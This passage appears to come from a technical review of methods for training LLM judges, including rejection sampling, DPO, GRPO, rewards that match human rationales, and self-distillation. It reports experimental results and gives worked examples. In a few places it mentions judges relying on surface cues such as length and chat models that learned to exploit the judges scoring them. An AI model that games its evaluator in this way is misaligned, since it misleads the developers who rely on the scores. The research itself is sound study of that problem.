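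A mathematical guarantee doesn't replace these tests. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the error rate of a fine-tuned safety judge. The limit depends on the judge's errors in training, the number of training records and how many bits it takes to describe what fine-tuning changed. A small change leaves little room to memorise the records, so it gives a tighter limit. But the guarantee assumes that future prompts and responses come from the same sources as the training data, and the developer has to recalculate the limit if those sources change. A judge that relies on length could still have a tight limit, because a rule such as "one sentence means a 3" takes very few bits to describe and makes few errors for as long as length keeps predicting the rating.

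### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Some evidence is more favourable to fine-tuned judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measures how often a judge contradicts itself, without human labels. The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had the judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders. Their first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

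| Fine-tuned judge | Easy: base model | Easy: judge | Hard: base model | Hard: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.490 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | 0.429 | 0.213 | 0.815 | 0.528 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.765 | 0.592 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.573 | 0.440 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.687 | 0.757 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 0.429 | 0.369 | 0.815 | 0.643 |

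Fine-tuning reduced the inconsistency in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On the easy set, M-Prometheus-3B gave inconsistent verdicts on about four of the 15 pairs per question, compared with about eight for its base model. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B on the hard set, which the researchers attribute to biases in its training data. These gains make a judge more useful, because when its verdict changes with the order of the answers, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

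The paper also uses consistency as a stand-in for accuracy. Its second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, so the measure gives a minimum number of errors. Across 13 prompted models, both measures closely tracked the error rate on human-labelled pairs, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.88.

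But a minimum number of errors doesn't limit how many errors a judge can make. A judge that always prefers the longer summary, or one that calls every pair a tie, never contradicts itself and always produces a perfectly consistent ranking. The correlation comes from general-purpose models, whose consistency probably improves along with their other abilities. Fine-tuning on references with a strong surface cue could make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

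M-Prometheus-7B was about half as inconsistent as its base model on the easy set, but slightly less accurate on RewardBench in Pombal and colleagues' tests. This suggests that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, though the comparison is rough because the test questions differ.

A fixed set of criteria may explain part of the gain in consistency. The researchers found that prompted judges seem to apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, its inconsistency fell by 16.1%. A fine-tuned judge that always looks for omissions would get a similar benefit, even on questions where omissions matter less than mistakes.

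### Separating the wording from the content

To find out how much a judge's ratings depend on the wording of its reference explanations, a developer could keep the inputs and ratings the same and change only the explanations. Several versions of the training data would be useful:

| Explanations in the training data | Explanation for the 3-rated gift-wrapping summary | What it means if the ratings are as accurate as before |
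|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | "The cost of the wrapping is missing." | The teacher's exact wording didn't matter |
| Shuffled among records with the same rating | "It leaves out the delivery date", from another chat | The judge didn't need reasons specific to each summary |
| Shuffled among all records | "It covers every point", from a summary rated 5 | The judge didn't need explanations that agree with the rating |
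| Blank text of the same length | None | The judge didn't need the content of the explanations at all |

The developer should train the same base model on the same number of records from each version, then test the ratings on both outside data and data from the original source. If shuffling the explanations doesn't hurt the ratings on the original test set but hurts them a lot on outside data, the explanations were teaching something that a surface cue could replace only on data from the original source. The loss on the original explanations wouldn't be a useful measure, because training on paraphrases would raise it even if the judge had become better at rating.

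The order of the parts affects how to interpret the results. Suppose the explanation comes before the rating and the developer shuffles explanations only among records with the same rating. An explanation about a delivery date has nothing to do with gift wrapping, but its critical tone still shows that the rating is low. The judge can learn to choose a tone that suits the summary and then a rating that suits the tone. Its ratings might therefore stay accurate even if its explanations became useless. If the developer instead shuffles among all records, the explanation no longer predicts the rating, and the judge has to learn to ignore it and rate from the summary.

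Some experiments described earlier resemble parts of this design. Zhang and colleagues found that traces from two reasoning models worked about equally well, so the teacher's style may have mattered little, though the models' reasons may have differed too. Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that blank rationales worked about as well as no rationales, but their tasks didn't include judging. TRACT's second stage paired some explanations with ratings they didn't support, with no apparent harm. But those explanations came from a judge trained on the same data and were mostly sensible, whereas a random shuffle would pair ratings with explanations about the wrong chat.

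A simpler check is to leave out the explanation at test time. In the original experiments with the consistency measures, which used prompted models, this made Llama-3.1-8B much less consistent on the easy set, where its score rose from 0.221 to 0.364 (lower scores mean more consistency). Qwen3-4B hardly changed, at 0.126 with explanations and 0.129 without, and one version of DeepSeek-V3 became more consistent on the hard set, where its score fell from 0.467 to 0.349. Explanations therefore affected the verdicts of some models and may have done little for others. The check is harder to interpret for a fine-tuned judge, because a judge that has always written its explanation first has never learned to give a rating without one.

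## Training on verdicts and on better and worse judgements

Supervised fine-tuning on reference explanations penalises a correct criticism whose wording differs from the reference. A developer can avoid this by keeping only the reference rating. A model, often the judge itself, then writes several judgements of each response, and the effect of each explanation depends on the verdict it leads to:

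| Method | Explanation that ends in the reference verdict | Explanation that ends in another verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Becomes more likely | Has no effect |
| Preference pairs | Becomes more likely relative to a worse judgement | Becomes less likely relative to a better one |
| Reinforcement learning | Becomes more likely | Becomes less likely |

None of these methods checks the judge's reasons. If the judge gives the gift-wrapping summary a 3 because it is only one sentence long, the 3 still matches the reference rating, and training makes that reasoning more likely.

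### Rejection sampling

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, used rejection sampling to train two judges called FARE, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. They wanted to avoid a teacher's explanations, which differ from the judge's own way of writing, and they considered reinforcement learning too slow for 2.5 million records. Their training runs in rounds:

1. The judge writes four judgements of each record in a batch.
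2. A program compares the verdicts with the reference. It keeps one correct judgement at random and drops the record if all four are wrong.
3. The researchers fine-tune the judge on the kept judgements with ordinary cross-entropy.
4. The updated judge starts on a new batch.

The smaller judge went through 50,000 records per round and the larger one 250,000. The smaller judge first learned from one round of judgements by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the training wasn't entirely free of a teacher's influence.

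Suppose that, for the gift-wrapping summary, the judge gives a 3 because the price is missing in 30% of its attempts, a 3 because the summary is only one sentence long in 20%, and a 5 in the remaining 50%. The chance that at least one of four attempts gives a 3 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. When a judgement is kept, it cites the missing price 60% of the time and the length 40%. If the judge learned to reproduce the kept judgements exactly, it would cite length, the bad reason, in 40% of its attempts instead of 20%. Over many chats, the filter keeps good reasons more often than bad ones, because good reasons lead to the reference verdict more often. This advantage disappears if length predicts the reference rating as well as the missing price does.

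Rejection sampling improved FARE's verdicts. On JudgeBench, where a pair counted only if the judge was right in both orders, gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.4% to 64.3% when it became FARE-20B. On ProcessBench, where the judge has to find the first wrong step in a maths solution, the score rose from 73.9 to 84.4. The researchers also had both models pick the best of ten answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. gpt-oss-20B picked a right answer 29.8% of the time and FARE-20B 49.9%, while a perfect judge would have reached 53.5%. However, FARE's training data included questions from MATH. On CHAMP, a maths set that wasn't in the training data, the gain was smaller, from 35.9% to 42.2%.

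Explanations seem to have contributed little to the verdicts of FARE-8B, the smaller judge. Its average accuracy on five pairwise benchmarks was 66.0% when it wrote an explanation before its verdict and 69.2% when it gave the verdict alone, and its ProcessBench score was about the same either way. FARE-20B's pairwise accuracy was about the same with or without explanations, but its ProcessBench score fell from 84.4 to 73.3 without them. When it gave verdicts alone, FARE-20B also had to skip the reasoning that gpt-oss-20B writes by default, which may account for the drop.

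FARE could give bare verdicts, without explanations, because its training data included them. Xu and colleagues deleted the explanation from 40% of the judgements kept for training the smaller judge and 60% of those kept for the larger one, so that part of the training signal would concern only the verdict. They tried shares from 30% to 70% and found no clear trend. They didn't report a version trained without bare verdicts, so these runs don't show how much the bare verdicts helped.

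Xu and colleagues also tested the order of the records, though only with the smaller judge. In each round, the judge learned first from records on which all four attempts had been right, and last from those with only one right. Compared with a random order, this raised its ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0 but made almost no difference on pairs of responses. This may be because a judge can easily pick the better of two responses by chance, but rarely names the right step in a long solution that way. One correct verdict in four on a pair is worse than guessing, so its explanation is probably of little use for training.

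### The preference loss

Rejection sampling throws away the wrong judgements, although they show the judge what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses them. It trains on pairs, each consisting of a good judgement g and a bad judgement b of the same input x, with the loss

L = −ln σ(β · [ln(p(g | x) / p₀(g | x)) − ln(p(b | x) / p₀(b | x))])

Here p is the probability that the judge being trained gives a judgement, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the good judgement has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the bad one. The loss falls as the first logarithm rises relative to the second.

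At the start of training, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the good judgement by 5 and lowers that of the bad one by 5. The difference between the logarithms is then 10, and the loss falls to 0.31. As the difference grows, the pair has less influence on the judge.

A smaller β lets the judge move further from the frozen copy before this happens.

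The loss depends only on the difference, so it would also be 0.31 if the good judgement had become less likely by 5 and the bad one by 15. To prevent this, some developers add cross-entropy on the good judgement:

L′ = L − α · ln p(g | x)

DPO trains the explanation more selectively than cross-entropy does. If both judgements begin "The summary gives the customer's question", those words cancel out because they have the same probability in both. The signal starts where the texts diverge, for example where one continues "but leaves out the price" and the other "and everything the agent said". From there, however, DPO treats every word of the good judgement as better, including irrelevant remarks. The added cross-entropy term also trains the judge on the shared opening, and if a teacher wrote the good judgement, the term again penalises the judge for a correct paraphrase.

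### Pairs from a teacher's right and wrong verdicts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, trained three judges at Salesforce, with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters, on 680,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 judgements of each input. Those whose verdict matched the existing label became good examples and the others bad ones. The researchers made three kinds of pair:

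- An explanation and verdict, against another explanation and a wrong verdict (70% of the pairs).
- The same verdicts without their explanations (15%).
- The response itself, which the judge has to reconstruct from a correct judgement (15%). The good example is the original response, and the bad one is a guess by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In the last kind, the judge might read that a summary of the gift-wrapping chat "leaves out the price" and scored 3, then have to write that summary. The researchers hoped this would teach the judge what sort of response deserves a given judgement.

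They used DPO with the added cross-entropy term, then trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge without some of the pairs:

| Training | Pairs: accuracy | Single ratings: correlation | Classification: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 0.55 | 82.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 73.2% | 0.66 | 82.8% |
| DPO without bare verdicts | 76.3% | 0.68 | 84.3% |
| DPO without reconstruction | 80.3% | 0.70 | 84.8% |
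| DPO with all three kinds of pair | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |

Training on bare verdicts improved accuracy on pairs by 4.6 points, even though the judge still wrote an explanation at test time. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because a long explanation dilutes the training signal from the verdict. The reconstruction task added little, and the ratings were slightly better without it. All the accuracies on pairs are probably a little too high, because on most benchmarks the researchers ran both orders of the responses and reported the better result.

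The judges' explanations were mostly true. GPT-4 broke them into simple statements and checked each one. The smallest judge scored 83 out of 100 and the largest 93, compared with 83 for critiques written by people. These scores measure only factual accuracy, so a trivial criticism could still score well.

These judges were also a good starting point for a narrower task. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter judge further on 12,500 pairs of responses based on a source text, then tested it on comparisons of summaries and similar responses. It scored 55.6%, compared with 45.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the same pairs. Both did best at the smallest β the researchers tried, 0.01.

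### Pairs written to order

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes another 8-billion-parameter judge, which its developers trained on 577,000 records from 16 public datasets. They chose a wrong verdict for each record rather than collecting a model's mistakes. For a choice between two responses, the wrong verdict is the response that the reference did not prefer, and for a reference rating of 3 it would be a 1 or a 5. They then prompted a model to argue for the right verdict and, separately, for the wrong one. As in the Prometheus data, the verdict comes before the explanation.

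This method provides a bad judgement for every record, and since the same model writes both the good and bad judgements, general style offers few clues about which is better. But an argument for a verdict the model wouldn't otherwise give may sound forced. The judge could then learn to avoid forced arguments rather than to check the summary against the chat.

The model's explanation also didn't fit the assigned verdict in 23.7% of the bad judgements and 0.8% of the good ones. The developers removed the inconsistent good judgements, and the finished judge contradicted itself in about 0.1% of 3,000 test outputs.

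Like the Salesforce judges, Selene Mini was trained on a mixture of full judgements (70%) and bare verdicts (30%), using DPO with the cross-entropy term at α = 1. In the developers' own tests, its average score over three types of task was 0.756, against 0.660 for its base model and 0.749 for the smallest Salesforce judge. Its agreement with medical experts rose from 64% to 74%, and with labels on financial questions from 66% to 72%. On LFQA, a set of comparisons between long answers, it scored 69%, below its base model's 73%.

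### Pairs from the judge's own judgements

Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, used neither a teacher's samples nor assigned verdicts for their pairs. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the data for the Prometheus models. The resulting judge wrote ten judgements of each input, and the researchers paired those with the reference score against those at least two points away from it. They ran DPO on 5,000 training records, had the improved judge write new judgements of another 500, and ran DPO again. They compared this with rejection sampling from the same fine-tuned judge:

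| Training | RewardBench: accuracy | BiGGen Bench: correlation with people | Feedback Bench: correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Then rejection sampling | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Then two rounds of DPO | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

Rejection sampling added nothing here, although it worked well for FARE. One likely reason is that this judge wrote new judgements of records it had already trained on, so its correct judgements contained little it hadn't learned. FARE trained on new records in every round, and on far more of them.

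When Trivedi and colleagues relaxed the two-point gap between paired scores to also allow pairs one point apart, the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.46, lower than before DPO. A judge that gives the gift-wrapping summary a 4 instead of a 3 may have sensible reasons, and training against them could do harm. The researchers also had the judge rate its own judgements, including the quality of the reasons. This worked less well than comparing scores with the reference, because the judge tended to favour judgements that gave high scores.

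The benefit to the explanations is less certain. People preferred the final judge's explanations to those of the fine-tuned judge 55% of the time, and to those of the rejection-sampling judge 69% of the time. The 62% in the paper's abstract appears to be the average of the two. The 55% is only slightly better than chance, which is unsurprising because the training signal depends only on the score.

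Without explanations, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench also rose after DPO, from 0.69 to 0.74. The paper's table contradicts its text, which states that DPO made the judge much worse in this setting. On BiGGen Bench, the judge's correlation with human judgements stayed at 0.48 without explanations, so DPO improved it only when the judge wrote its reasons first.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

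In reinforcement learning with a verdict-only reward, a judgement earns r = 1 if its verdict matches the reference and r = 0 if it doesn't. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turns these rewards into an update by comparing several judgements of the same input. The advantage of judgement i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The update then changes the log-probability of every token in judgement i in proportion to Aᵢ. It limits how far one step can change a token's probability, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

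Suppose the judge writes eight judgements of the gift-wrapping summary and two of them give the correct rating, 3. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two correct judgements have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. If six were correct, each would have an advantage of only 0.58. If all eight were correct, or all wrong, every advantage would be 0 and the record would have no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes rewards of 1 and −1, which some developers use, produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out that division.

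Every token in a judgement gets the same advantage, whatever it contributes. If one of the two correct judgements mentions the missing price and the other mentions only the summary's length, both explanations get an advantage of 1.73. A judgement that mentions the missing price but ends with an incorrect rating of 4 gets −0.58, so training makes its correct criticism less likely.

Over many records, a reason that has nothing to do with quality is sometimes followed by the reference verdict and sometimes not, so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel. They add up to a penalty if the judge's other reasons lead to the reference verdict more often. Rejection sampling lacks this correction because it doesn't penalise verdicts that differ from the reference. Neither method stops the judge from relying on a surface cue that predicts the reference rating, so its verdicts can improve while its reasons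 get worse.

### When supervised fine-tuning does better

The experiments on preference pairs support going beyond supervised fine-tuning, but Anugraha and colleagues got worse results from reinforcement learning than from more supervised fine-tuning. They took a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on 50,000 of their multilingual records, each with reference reasoning, and trained it on another 50,000, using either more supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a reward for the verdict. The judge trained with GRPO made poor use of the rubric and often reached the correct verdict without following the criteria properly, which is direct evidence that rewarding only the verdict can leave bad reasoning in place.

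Both versions learned from the same number of records, but supervised fine-tuning had more information per record. Each of its records included reasoning by gpt-oss-120B, a model about 30 times as large as the judge, while GRPO trained without this reasoning. The researchers also kept only fine-tuning records on which the reasoning led to the correct verdict. The result is a good reason to use a strong teacher's reasoning when it is available, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is worse for a developer who has only ratings.

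Hu and Chong had reference reasoning for only 8.7% of the training records for SWE-CRITIX, their judge of coding agents. They used supervised fine-tuning on those records and GRPO on the rest, with eight judgements per record. 9.6% of the base model's outputs had no readable verdict, but after fine-tuning every output had one. GRPO then produced most of the gain in accuracy, but it took 533 hours on 128 processors, while fine-tuning took 15 hours on 128 older ones.

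The gain also varied with the source of the coding tasks. On the largest source, accuracy rose from 56% to 66% with fine-tuning and to 82% with GRPO. On the smallest, it fell from 60% to 52% with fine-tuning and reached only 62% with GRPO, below the 68% that approving every attempt would have scored. Hu and Chong haven't yet assessed whether the judge's reasoning is sound.

They also do not show whether GRPO alone would have been enough. Trivedi and colleagues found that fine-tuning before preference training helped. One round of DPO after fine-tuning reached 0.73 on RewardBench and a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements on BiGGen Bench, while DPO without fine-tuning first reached 0.67 and 0.44.

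FARE's results are only weak evidence that rejection sampling is better than reinforcement learning for training judges. On JudgeBench, FARE-8B scored 55.7%, while two judges trained by reinforcement learning, J1-8B and RM-R1-14B, scored 42.0% and 46.9%. But the model that FARE-8B's rounds of rejection sampling started from already scored 48.3%, more than either of them, and the judges also learned from different data.

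Liu and colleagues' experiment with a gpt-oss-120B teacher is a fairer test of whether a judge needs reference reasoning before reinforcement learning. Judges trained without that reasoning agreed with the teacher almost as often, but the chat models trained under those judges learned to exploit them.

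## Rewarding the right reasons instead of the reference wording

A developer can use human explanations without requiring the judge to reproduce their wording. The developer can reward the judge when its reasons mean the same as a person's, or show it a person's explanation during training and teach it to judge equally well without one.

### Matching reasons by meaning

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how many of a person's reasons a judge also gives. They took human explanations from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split each into separate reasons, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates. Their test set contains 1,000 pairs of responses, with three to seven human reasons for each pair. The judge lists its reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict.

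A procedure called MetaJudge compares the two lists. It prompts another language model to score, from 0 to 1, how fully a reason from the judge makes the same point as a human reason. A paraphrase can earn 1, while a complaint that a response is "illogical", without saying where, earns 0. Each reason can count in only one match, and MetaJudge uses the set of matches with the highest total score. Rationale consistency is that total as a share of the number of human reasons, averaged over N comparisons:

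RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / |Hₖ|

Here Sₖ is the highest total for comparison k, and |Hₖ| is the number of human reasons.

Suppose a person compares the gift-wrapping summary with a better one and gives two reasons against it: it leaves out the price, and it leaves out the friend's birthday. One judge writes "It omits the cost of the wrapping" and "It doesn't mention what the gift is for". If both reasons match fully, this judge's consistency is 1, even though its wording is mostly different from the person's. Another judge writes "It leaves out the price and the birthday" as a single reason. Each of a judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so this judge gets 0.5. This rule stops a judge from covering a whole list with one broad complaint, but here it also penalises a judge for harmlessly combining two points.

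Extra reasons don't lower the score, so in tests every judge has to list the same number, for example five.

### One verdict, two sets of reasons

In one comparison, the user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a "count limit 100" and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. People preferred response B and gave four reasons. Response A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

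OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose response B. o3 gave three of the four human reasons, missing the hashtags, so its consistency was 75%. o3-mini gave none. It praised response B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check whether the ads kept to the limit.

The human list is open to dispute, though. "Count limit 100" could also mean 100 words, and the four ads in response A total only about 65. A judge that read the limit this way would lose a match even though its interpretation is defensible.

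Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best had a rationale consistency of about 0.4. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. It is hard to say how poor 0.4 is, because the paper doesn't report how well one person's reasons match another's. The five-reason limit also makes a perfect score impossible on comparisons with six or seven human reasons. GPT-5 wrote the lists of human reasons, which may favour models that divide up faults the way it does.

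The paper calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that strategically behaves well in training so it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini had such a strategy. A judge that favours emoji can pick the right response simply because that response happens to contain them.

### A reward for reasons and verdict together

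To train a judge, Wang and colleagues turn the matches into a reward. They use average precision, which depends on where the matching reasons appear in the judge's list:

A = (1/|H|) Σₖ P(k) · m(k)

Here m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason has a match and 0 if it doesn't, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that have a match. The full reward is A · v, where v is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

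Suppose there are two human reasons and the judge lists four. If its first and third reasons match, A is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If its third and fourth match, A is (1/3 + 2/4)/2, or 0.42. The judge therefore gets a higher reward by putting the important reasons first. Adding a reason at the end rarely lowers A, so the reward also encourages long lists.

The judge learns from this reward through GRPO. In the earlier gift-wrapping example, two of the eight judgements gave the correct rating, one because of the missing price and one because of the summary's length. With a verdict-only reward, both had an advantage of 1.73. If the missing price is the only human reason, the new reward is 1 for the judgement that mentions it and 0 for the other seven. The price judgement's advantage rises to 2.65 and the length judgement's falls to −0.38, so training now makes the argument about length less likely.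 The judge can also learn from the new reward when all eight verdicts are correct, which is impossible with a verdict-only reward.

The drawback of multiplying the two parts is that a correct verdict with no matching reason gets no reward, just like a wrong verdict, even if the judge found a good reason that the person overlooked.

### What the judges gained

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, once with this reward and once with a reward for the verdict alone. They then tested the judges on JudgeBench and on RM-Bench, which measures whether a judge detects subtle errors and isn't misled by style.

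| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons and verdict | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons and verdict | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

During training, both rewards produced almost the same verdict accuracy. A developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the benefit of rewarding the reasons, which appeared on outside benchmarks. This suggests that rewarding the human reasons discouraged shortcuts that worked only on data like the training set.

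Training on reasons and verdicts raised rationale consistency on the HelpSteer3 test set from 25% to 37%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 21%. This test closely resembles the training reward. HelpSteer3's training and validation sets also share many records, so the judge may have memorised some of the reasons. On a second test, which used creative writing and different annotators, consistency was 24% before training, 17% after training on verdicts alone and 25% after training on both. The new reward prevented a decline on this unfamiliar material but hardly improved on the original model.

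Training on verdicts alone also made the judge's reasons shallower. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, the share fell below 0.1%. Some of that fall is probably because GPT-5 was prompted to keep only faults when it prepared the human reasons. Praise could therefore seldom match any of them, and a judge could get a higher reward simply by phrasing its reasons as criticisms.

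Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They therefore kept the verdict in the reward, though they report no figures for the contradictions.

A chat model trained with the combined-reward judge also did better on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, scoring 69.1% compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On the harder general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Arena-Hard-V2 relies on a model judge, and a chat model in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned to fool one version of it, so these scores are weaker evidence than human comparisons would be.

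### A bonus for good reasons

A developer can also reward reasons less strictly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and adds a bonus if the judge's main criticisms sufficiently resemble the human ones. A correct verdict with poor reasons therefore still earns more than a wrong verdict. *R-Align* (2026) is stricter and rewards a correct verdict only if another model finds that the reasons agree with the reference explanation.

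The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average score on seven benchmarks from 0.616 to 0.634. The paper reports an increase to 0.648, but the seven scores it lists average 0.634. When the judge could also earn the bonus with a wrong verdict, the average was 0.628.

The vocabulary of the explanations changed more. The judge trained with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its judgements, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts alone. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. Rewarding the meaning of human explanations therefore didn't push this judge towards a few stock phrases, though a larger vocabulary doesn't prove that its criticisms are better.

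### Errors in the matching and gaps in the human list

Both kinds of reward depend on how accurately a model compares the reasons. The researchers who developed the bonus labelled 49 critiques as correct or not, then tested three models on them. When the models compared each critique's main points with a human critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right label 92% of the time, GPT-5 mini 86% and GPT-4o mini 73%. Without the human critique, they were right 73%, 49% and 27% of the time. Even with a human critique, a weak model makes many mistakes, and each mistake in training rewards the wrong judgement.

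Wang and colleagues found that the choice of matching model mattered much less. Two matching models gave the judges nearly identical consistency scores, with an R² of 0.983. But each score is an average over many comparisons, so random errors mostly cancel out. They don't cancel out in the training reward, which depends on individual judgements. The agreement also doesn't show that either model matches reasons as a person would. However, the researchers trained with a small Qwen model and measured the final consistency with DeepSeek-R1, so the gain can't come only from quirks of the small model.

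Human reasons that are missing from the list are harder to deal with. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One response assumes the user means Geoffrey Howe. An annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, and Douglas Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers. GPT-5 discarded this remark as extraneous when it prepared the list of reasons.

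When GPT-5 later judged the same pair, its second reason, that the response had overlooked Douglas Hurd, was correct but not on the human list. Its other three reasons matched the three on that list, so its rationale consistency was still 100%. Under the training reward, however, matches in first, third and fourth place would score (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.81, and leaving out the correct point about Hurd would have raised the score to 1.

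For records without human explanations, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes another model that learns to predict the bonus. This model had to keep learning alongside the judge because its accuracy otherwise fell as the judge's critiques changed.

### A judge that teaches itself

Hong and colleagues use human explanations without extracting or matching reasons. Their judge first writes a judgement from only the question and the two responses. The same model then gets the annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation too, and computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in that judgement. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the explanation (as the student) towards those it gives with the explanation (as the teacher). The method is called self-distillation because the same model plays both roles.

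For a judgement of T tokens, the loss is

L = (1/T) Σₜ KL( p(· | sₜ) ‖ p(· | sₜ, z) )

Here sₜ is the input and the judgement so far, z is the human explanation, and KL is the divergence used earlier to compare distributions of ratings. Each update changes only the student. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so they change slowly.

Suppose the judge has just written "It" about the gift-wrapping summary. The student gives "omits" a probability of 0.6, "leaves" 0.1 and "includes" 0.3. With an explanation about the missing price, the teacher gives them 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. The three terms of the divergence are 0, −0.13 and 0.54, for a total of 0.41. The penalty is almost entirely for "includes", which would start a false statement about the price. Cross-entropy on a reference that continues with "leaves" would instead have penalised the judge for preferring "omits".

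The judge also avoids exposure bias because it trains on its own text. Unlike a verdict-only reward, the loss gives each token its own signal. The loss doesn't contain the reference verdict, but an explanation of why one response is better usually reveals it, so the teacher will tend to favour that verdict.

Wording can still affect training. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model to solve maths problems. When the teacher was given a complete reference solution, it lowered the probability of almost every token, even in a correct attempt, because the reference solved the problem differently and used other phrases. The method worked better when the teacher was given a critique that repeated the model's correct steps and changed only the wrong ones. On average, the model answered 36% of problems correctly after training with the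 critique and 31% after training with the reference solution, but the test had only 30 problems and the researchers chose the checkpoint that scored best on them.

An annotator's short explanation contains less wording to copy than a full solution does, but it may still lead the teacher to favour a particular name for a fault.

### Where an explanation narrows the choice of words

Hong and colleagues measure this effect by how much the explanation lowers the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next token. The entropy shift at token t is

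ΔHₜ = H(student) − H(teacher)

Suppose the student is about to name its first criterion and gives "completeness", "accuracy", "clarity" and "brevity" a probability of 0.25 each. Its entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. The teacher, whose input includes an explanation that the price is missing, gives "completeness" 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.17. The shift is the difference, 1.22, and it is positive because the explanation narrowed the choice. At another point, the student may be almost certain of "brevity", while the teacher spreads its probability across "brevity", "completeness", "coverage" and "detail". The shift is then negative because the explanation widened the choice.

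In one example, an annotator described a response as "difficult to read", and the teacher gave the word "Readability" a probability close to 1. In another, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as a criterion for a story, but the annotator cared about verifiable facts. The teacher instead spread its probability over words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

The researchers suspected that training on tokens where the explanation narrows the choice teaches the judge to repeat particular phrases. They therefore ranked the tokens in each judgement by entropy shift and left the top 70% out of the loss. This removes the tokens where the explanation narrows the choice most, but also many where it changes little. In a sample of 102 judgements, the 30% of tokens with the highest shifts and the 30% with the lowest each had a loss per token 20 to 28 times that of the middle 40%, so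 leaving out 70% of the tokens removes only about half of the total loss.

Where the explanation narrowed the choice of criterion, the teacher's top choice was closer in meaning to the annotator's reason with the right explanation (average similarity 0.71) than with an explanation from another record (0.65).

### Testing the choice of tokens

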